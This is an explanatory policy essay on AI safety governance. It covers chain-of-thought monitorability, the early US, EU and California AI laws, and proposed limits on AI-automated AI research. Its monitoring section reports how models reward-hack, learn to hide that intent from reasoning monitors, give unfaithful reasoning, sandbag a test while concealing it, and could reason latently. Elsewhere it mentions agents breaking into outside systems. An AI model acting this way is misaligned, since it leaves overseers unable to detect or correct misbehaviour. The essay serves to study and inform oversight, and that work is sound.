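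The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their results and, with some exceptions, their code. Auditors would check that a company had published, and would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. Suppose a company spends $100 million of compute on a training trick that would be worth $300 million if no other company had it. If the company keeps the trick secret, it gains $200 million. If it has to publish, its rivals copy the trick, and it has spent $100 million for little or no advantage. It would do better to use that compute for actual safety research.

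But publication may lead a company to keep its best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, and researchers may learn less about its newest models from experiments on outdated code. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions, but companies could use each exception to hide capability work.

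Requiring publication also doesn't stop honest safety research from improving capabilities, and it makes those improvements available to everyone. The AI Futures Project models a rule that leaves 5% of compute for capability research and reserves 25% for safety. The project assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. This would double the effective capability effort, from 5% to 10% of compute, though only a fifth of the safety effort contributes to capabilities.

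Research that advances both safety and capability can still be worth funding. In the earlier example, a project that brings the defense forward by 18 months and the threat by six cuts the period of exposure from two years to one. If it brings the defense forward by six months and the threat by a year, that period grows to two and a half years. Funders need to estimate which date a project will move further, but they don't need to classify it as safety or capability research. Even in hindsight, this is hard to judge. Researchers still disagree about whether training models with human feedback did more for safety or for the race to build more capable models.

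## Can a training method adopted now cost a safety tool later?

Reinforcement learning also gave AI developers a safety tool, largely by luck. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought often reveals what a model is about to do. The tool is fragile, and a company could break it for ordinary business reasons.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task properly. Although GPT-4o was the weaker model, having it read o3-mini's chain of thought could work far better than having it check only actions and answers. Some of the reasoning openly stated the plan. OpenAI gives the example "Let's hack", which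 is much easier to spot than a trick buried in 10,000 lines of code.

### Why can people read it?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) traces this visibility to the transformer. Information passes through the network's layers in order, and a result from a late layer cannot go back to an early one. To continue a long calculation, the model has to write something down and then read it. A transformer with 100 layers can perform at most about 100 steps in sequence without writing. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain has about 100,000 steps, but it passes repeatedly through the written text. A plan that needs many dependent steps, such as copying a model out of a company's servers unnoticed, should therefore leave traces in the text.

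People can read these traces because models first learn to write from human text. Reinforcement learning then usually rewards only the final answer, so leaving its plans out of the trace doesn't directly earn a model more reward. Companies could change either the design or the way they give rewards.

On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this a weaker basis for monitoring because it is only a tendency and training can change it.

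### What happens when training grades the reasoning?

Companies have good reasons to grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Penalizing length can save money, since halving the reasoning halves the cost of producing it. Grading each step can help when the final answer is hard to check. A company that shows the reasoning to customers will also want it to be inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues think some grading of this kind might make models safer.

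But a model can avoid a penalty for hacking either by not hacking or by not mentioning it. Suppose a hack earns 10 extra points, and a monitor that reads the reasoning takes away 15 whenever it notices one:

| Behavior | Chance the monitor notices | Average extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| No hack | – | 0 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 90% | −3.5 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 20% | 7 |

Training would push this model toward hacks it does not mention. A penalty above 50 would make honest work the best option, but only if the monitor kept catching a fifth of the unmentioned hacks.

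Baker and colleagues similarly found that training against the monitor helped at first, but with more training the model learned to hide its intent and kept misbehaving. They recommend accepting a "monitorability tax", which means giving up the gains from grading the reasoning so that the reasoning stays informative.

### Google's training accident

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a small training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). No production model came out of the run.

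Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the start of training with the end. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared, fell by 61%. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in the number of words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had more than halved, when it had increased.

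Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But comparing two runs cannot show how strongly a much larger model would react. It also doesn't show that this model was deliberately concealing anything, since training may have favored solutions with less commentary. Even after the drop, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so a monitor that read the reasoning would still have been useful.

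OpenAI had made the same mistake while training several models it later released. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review of that investigation estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has also accidentally trained on written reasoning, according to the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*. A little grading may do little harm, but three leading companies have each broken a rule that sounds easy to follow.

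### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A company could also let a model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese". Its commercial attraction is that words are a very narrow channel. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000\approx 17\text{ bits}.$$

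The internal state behind that token might hold 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits, which is almost 10,000 times as much as the token itself. No real network would use all that capacity, but using even a small part of it could let a model write much less and give customers their answers sooner.

A milder technique, recurrent depth, runs the same text through the network's layers more than once. In September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes the reaction. In the example with 100 layers, a second pass raises the longest chain of steps the model can take without writing anything from 100 to 200. By comparison, a model that could carry its full internal state across 1,000 tokens would have 100,000 such steps.

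Astra is much closer to the mild version. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the company's frontier models had a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Pachocki, Korbak and others, still feared that the natural next step was to scale up the technique until the written reasoning became useless for oversight.

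### Is the reasoning becoming less informative anyway?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow a model's chain of thought) from coverage (whether the chain of thought contains the reasoning that led to the answer). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost more coverage than legibility. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the model's lower monitorability to shorter reasoning that often omits the evidence a monitor needs.

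When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed in three test settings but persisted in two others. One of those two used health questions with a patient's opinion added by the testers. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of the opinion. The reasoning was unfaithful because the reasons it gave were not the whole cause of the answers.

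OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. They tested whether models could control their written reasoning by asking them to follow rules in it, such as using only lowercase or avoiding certain words. They also tested how well models could solve problems without writing any reasoning.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
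|---|---|---|---|
| Control over reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over reasoning (UK institute) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK institute) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the last figure. The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

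OpenAI's models are not unusual in this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

Models can also become harder to monitor for reasons other than grading and latent reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, improves its ability to reason without writing, as do some changes to the network. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will get harder to monitor as companies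 scale them up.

If they are right, a company that avoids both dangerous choices will still lose some of the tool's usefulness. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that greater capability explains the whole decline. Its author would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, and suspects something else in Astra's design or training accounts for the rest. That would be better news, because OpenAI could change that design or training.

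### What have the companies promised?

OpenAI has had a rule against supervising its models' reasoning since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the company hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good, and partly to stop rivals from training on it. Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

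Promises about future designs are vaguer. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that the company has not defined the limit. In September, Korbak, then at OpenAI, called for the leading companies to jointly commit to never training a frontier model that reasons this way. The 2025 paper asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the European Union's code of practice instead has developers file them with the EU's AI Office.

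### Would the damage last?

Under the four-part test, grading the reasoning looks like a recoverable mistake. A company can instead reward only the answer, as OpenAI and Google say they have chosen to do. The feedback is weak, since a company can stop grading the reasoning in its next training run. Some of the damage could carry over if the company trains new models on text from an old one, but it can filter or replace that text.

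It also seems possible to restore lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more informative, including in models whose monitorability had already deteriorated. Nobody has established how well the improvement holds up under further training or against a model that adapts to evade the monitor.

Latent reasoning would be much harder to undo. A company could refuse to use it, but if it makes models much better or cheaper, a rival would probably adopt it and take customers. Engineers would then build chips and software around it, as they did around the transformer. Alex Mallen, another researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, adds that groups of AI agents might communicate in internal numbers because it is more efficient, which would make a return to words hugely expensive.

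The more efficient latent reasoning becomes, the more it would cost developers to return to reasoning in words. If latent reasoning did the same work with half the computing power, going back would double the computing bill, and if later improvements reduced the computing power needed to a fifth, going back would raise the bill fivefold. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests a cheaper remedy, a second model that translates the internal reasoning into text, but developers would need a way to check whether the translation was accurate.

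Researchers could tell which choices to avoid, but not how long the tool would last if everyone avoided them. Korbak and colleagues named both grading and latent reasoning as threats in July 2025, 15 months before Google published its figures. But in early 2026 OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, and its research indicated that reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its reasoning. By September Korbak was reporting that Astra's control had grown during reinforcement learning.

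### Is written reasoning worth protecting?

Some critics think that written reasoning was never reliable enough to deserve this much trouble. It is always incomplete, and *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue. Astra's results support part of this criticism. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for Sol.

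But Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems too hard to solve without writing and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. Incriminating reasoning is therefore still very useful evidence that a model is unsafe, even though clean-looking reasoning is poor evidence that it is safe. Greenblatt relied heavily on written reasoning to investigate an incident this year in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As models solve harder problems without writing, fewer dangerous plans may be difficult enough to require written reasoning.

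Monitoring a model's actions can make up for some of the loss, and it worked better on Astra than on Sol. It helps much less against deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed or held back.

Inspecting a model's internal numbers could, in principle, reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Pachocki wants to train monitors to do this, alongside monitors that read the text. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that turning such methods into reliable tools would take further research breakthroughs. Developers would also have to avoid penalizing models for what the new monitors flag, because that could again teach the models to evade monitoring.

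Even if inspection eventually works better, developers have a reason to keep the chain-of-thought text until then, because they can use it to check what the new tools find. But *Astra is hard to monitor* gives a very high probability that by September 2027 chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be able to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for. If that happens and reliable inspection takes until 2029, developers will have neither method in the years between.

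## Do the first AI rules last?

A company can drop a promise about how it trains its models as soon as the promise becomes inconvenient, but laws are harder to drop. That is why many people who worry about superintelligence want laws soon, and why some critics fear that bad laws will be hard to remove. Several of the first AI rules did not last, although both sides assume that early rules do. President Trump revoked one after less than 15 months, California's governor vetoed another, and the European Union postponed some of its AI requirements six days before they were due to apply.

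Still, rules can produce increasing returns much as keyboards did. Suppose a developer pays $10 million to comply with the first AI law, $1 million for each later law that copies it, and $8 million for each law that makes different demands. Five matching laws would cost $14 million and five different ones $42 million, so the developer has good reason to lobby for copies. Lawmakers who want to avoid a fight also have a reason to reuse text that companies already accept.

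Rules also create jobs. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this official would license and oversee the independent verification organizations that assess the largest developers. If the bill passes, these organizations will depend on the law for their work and will probably defend it.

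But just after legislators pass a rule, few companies have spent much on compliance and nobody has built a career on it. If this account is right, a rule should be easiest to repeal or weaken before it takes effect.

### From company policies to state law

The main rules for frontier models grew out of documents that companies wrote for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Amodei says that when job candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says that after a few did, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's good influence, so his account needs some caution, but other developers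 did publish similar frameworks.

Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below that level. In July 2025 the EU's code of practice asked developers to write such a framework and share it with the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

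The FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and Trahan's office describes the federal bill with the same verbs in the same order. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarizes the FRONTIER Act's definition with the same phrase and the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

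One frontier developer has openly proposed this kind of copying. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the developer's blueprint, which would write SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then override the states.

The practice of publishing a framework lasted through all this copying, but the strongest promise from Seoul did not. SB 53 doesn't set a point at which a company must stop. A company has to follow its own framework, but it may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In April 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California therefore requires companies to have a framework but lets them decide most of what goes into it. A violation costs at most $1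 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would be stricter on this point. The verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far and likes that it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that they can change as models do. But if developers choose and pay their own assessors, as companies do with financial auditors, the assessors will have a reason to be lenient.

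The shared wording is good evidence that later drafters copied earlier texts, but weaker evidence that the early texts made the later rules mild. Companies fought strict proposals and tolerated mild ones, and probably would have done so whatever text lawmakers had started from.

### A threshold from a revoked order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Developers had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much at the time. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, and the policy database AGORA now lists it as defunct. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have crossed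 the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

By then, state lawmakers had already borrowed the figure:

| Rule | Compute threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | $10^{26}$ | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | Duties for these models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | $10^{26}$, plus training costs above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
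| California SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Signed December 2025 |

Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at $10^{26}$ operations. But before training a model, developers know roughly how much compute it will need, so a compute threshold can identify the model before anyone can test it. Reusing an existing number also avoids an argument over a new one.

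The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. Epoch AI projects that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. A model that exceeds the EU's threshold is only presumed to be highly capable. Its developer can argue that it is less capable than its compute suggests, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

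A fixed threshold catches more models every year. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In its conservative scenario, where investment soon levels off, there are still 61 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff could not look closely at that many. If the threshold were always a tenth of the largest training run, only about 11 models would exceed it in 2030.

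The trouble with raising it is that algorithms also improve. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3.5-fold a year. If lawmakers set the threshold at $10^{26}$ because models of that size worried them, the two figures soon move far apart:

| Years later | Compute that gives the same capability | Threshold that keeps up with the largest models |
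|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $2.9\times10^{25}$ | $4.6\times10^{26}$ |
| 2 | $8.2\times10^{24}$ | $2.1\times10^{27}$ |
| 3 | $2.3\times10^{24}$ | $9.7\times10^{27}$ |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with less compute than even the EU's threshold. Estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain, but even if the compute needed for the same capability only halved each year, it would fall to a quarter after two years. The same threshold therefore can't work for both a rule on the most advanced models and a rule against models that could help someone build a weapon. The first rule needs a threshold that rises, while the second needs one that falls or, better, a test of what the model can do.

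The laws differ in how easily officials can change their thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may raise or lower the EU's threshold, for example to account for better algorithms. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

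### The rules that did not last

Biden's order lasted 15 months but never became firmly established. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finished it, so companies had done little to adapt to the rule when Trump took office. The safety institute that the department set up alongside the order survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The frontier developer's blueprint would give it a bigger role.

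In June 2026 Trump restored a little of what he had revoked, with an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported.

SB 1047 never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One of Newsom's objections was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 dropped the shutdown and audit requirements but kept the compute threshold.

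In Europe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27 and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had already applied for almost a year, remained in force.

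These cases fit the idea that rules are weakest before companies have adapted to them. But there are only a few cases, and the rules that survived also tended to require less. SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, and it may be secure because companies have invested in compliance, or because it costs them so little that they have no reason to fight it.

The federal government has also tried to remove state rules wholesale. A 2025 budget bill would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would override state laws on AI development for three years unless Congress renewed the override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace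 three state laws on frontier developers but would not affect many others, such as those on companion chatbots. According to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, the FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft.

The effect of copying a state law into federal law depends on whether Congress also overrides state rules. If Congress adopts California's wording and lets states add to it, the wording becomes a national minimum, but if Congress forbids additions, California can no longer strengthen its own law. Developers have a fair complaint about conflicting state rules, as the $42 million in the earlier example suggests. But a single national rule also prevents states from trying out better ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for a strong federal minimum that lets states go further. They also want the government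 to set the safety standards and require independent audits.

Senators have their own proposals, including an AI kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In mid-September, none had a timetable for a vote. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

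### What does the White House Accord require?

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during testing.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

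1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

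The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The agreement is more specific than the Seoul commitments about outside auditing and the role of the board. But none of the four layers contains anything like the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The text leaves open turning the measures into law eventually. Anthropic's first safety policy came two years before SB 53. If the accord took as long to become law, it would do so in September 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive.

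On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force with a different task. It is to coordinate the federal government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. The announced mandate does not give them power to inspect a model or delay its release.

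Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. This arrangement resembles the accord's third layer, but Anthropic had promised it before the accord existed.

An executive order from the same day also directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term has the old one's legal definition, so a spam filter officially counts as super intelligence. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a permanent definition for Congress to put into law. If Congress adopts one this broad, any later law on superintelligence in the usual sense will have to use a different term.

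### Is it better to act early or wait?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, its course is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

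The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021 and organized it around uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the model behind it had too many uses to fit these categories. Lawmakers had to add separate duties for general-purpose models before passing the Act. If they had passed the original draft in 2022, they would have had to amend a law that companies were already preparing for.

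The choice can be written as a comparison. Let $b$ be the value of a year's protection from a rule, $q$ the chance that a rule written now is badly wrong, $q'$ the chance if lawmakers wait a year and learn more, and $r$ the cost of repairing a bad rule. Acting now is better when

$$b>(q-q')\,r.$$

If waiting a year to pass a law reduces the chance of a bad rule from 50% to 30%, and repairing a bad rule costs $10 billion, then passing the law now makes sense only if its protection during that year is worth at least $2 billion. If the law is easy to adjust and repair costs only $3 billion, the protection needs to be worth at least $600 million.

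This makes a good case for early rules that officials can change, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. It also makes a case for rules that produce information. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Even if its threshold is badly chosen, those reports can help lawmakers write a better law later, whereas a mistaken licensing scheme might give them little useful information.

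The formula leaves out politics, which can favor either side. Waiting can make a strong law easier to pass, because accidents change people's minds. After a summer of AI hacking incidents, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. But the companies get richer during the wait, and the first result of the public concern was a voluntary accord.

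Easy adjustment also has a drawback, because officials who can correct a rule without a new law can weaken it the same way, and companies will ask them to. Under the FRONTIER Act, raising the thresholds would keep the number of regulated developers manageable, but it would also be the simplest way for an administration friendly to the industry to exempt almost every developer.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, is meant to make them review the law. Results in the United States have been mixed. Congress wrote expiry dates into 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act and later made 14 permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not act. The main effect of a sunset clause is to make a law lapse when legislators cannot agree, and they have rarely agreed on AI.

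The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends heavily on which provision expires. A safety rule with such a clause would probably lapse because legislators did not act to renew it. In the Great American AI Act draft, the three-year limit applies to the override of state laws, so the states could regulate again if Congress did nothing. But if time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in those three years, and the states would regain their powers over models with horizons about a thousand times as long as when the override began.

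## How much time could limits on automated AI research buy?

Most AI laws now in force require developers to publish or report information. During 2026, AI researchers, company leaders and California lawmakers began to propose rules that would instead limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Even supporters rarely expect a national law of this kind to provide much more than a year of extra time.

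### From an open letter to a California bill

On July 28, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project quotes it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, according to IFP.

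In September Amodei went further, writing that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called on every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, on companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress, and on the United States to seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Axios reported in December that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed his call.

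On November 18, California's Government Operations Agency published a report recommending giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also called for independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

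In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a required waiting period between finishing a frontier model and using it to build the next one. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency lengthen the period.

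Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the postponement freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

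A week later, on December 7, State Senator Josh Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Other lawmakers introduced related bills the same day, including AB 1, which would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

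*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. From April 1, 2027, such a developer could use only a fixed percentage of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI research agents. It would also have to wait a fixed period after last changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before using that model to automate research. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the rate of progress or require a minimum share of compute for safety.

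The April date is ambitious. California's legislative session starts in earnest on January 4, and a new state law normally takes effect the following January unless two thirds of each chamber votes for it to take effect immediately. Governor Newsom, whose administration wrote the November report, leaves office in January, so his successor would have to sign the bill.

Some employees of the companies that would face limits support the legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists OpenAI's Jason Wolfe as a supporter of both SB 27 and AB 1, and reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. The pseudonymous Roon likes AB 1 but worries about limiting research to a percentage of compute. These individuals' views do not commit their employers. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, did not discuss the details but wrote that governments will need to define the "safe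 frontier" in law in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### How would the limits work?

In August the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing the American frontier, and SB 27 uses versions of two of them.

The bluntest option is a temporary pause, in which a government would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, but nobody could train a better frontier model. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation.

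A milder rule would set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with a million chips would then have 50,000 left for improving capabilities. The customer share could also end up improving capabilities if an outside firm used the company's models to produce training data and sold it back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

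Another option, which the AI Futures Project suggests, is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to do AI research. This rule restricts research little while AI is improving slowly and much more while it is improving fast. A nine-month-old model has about 41% of the newest model's time horizon if horizons double every seven months, but about 18% if they double every 3.6 months. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate should find the rule easy to accept, because if they are right it will hardly restrict anyone. The rule also gives the public access to a model before the model helps to build its successor, and delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or train the next model to serve its own goals.

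By contrast, minimum compute shares gain most of their time at relatively low levels of capability, before AI has taken over much of the research, according to the AI Futures Project's modeling. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. SB 27 combines the two approaches. Its cap would slow research from the first day, and its waiting period would matter more as AI did more of the work.

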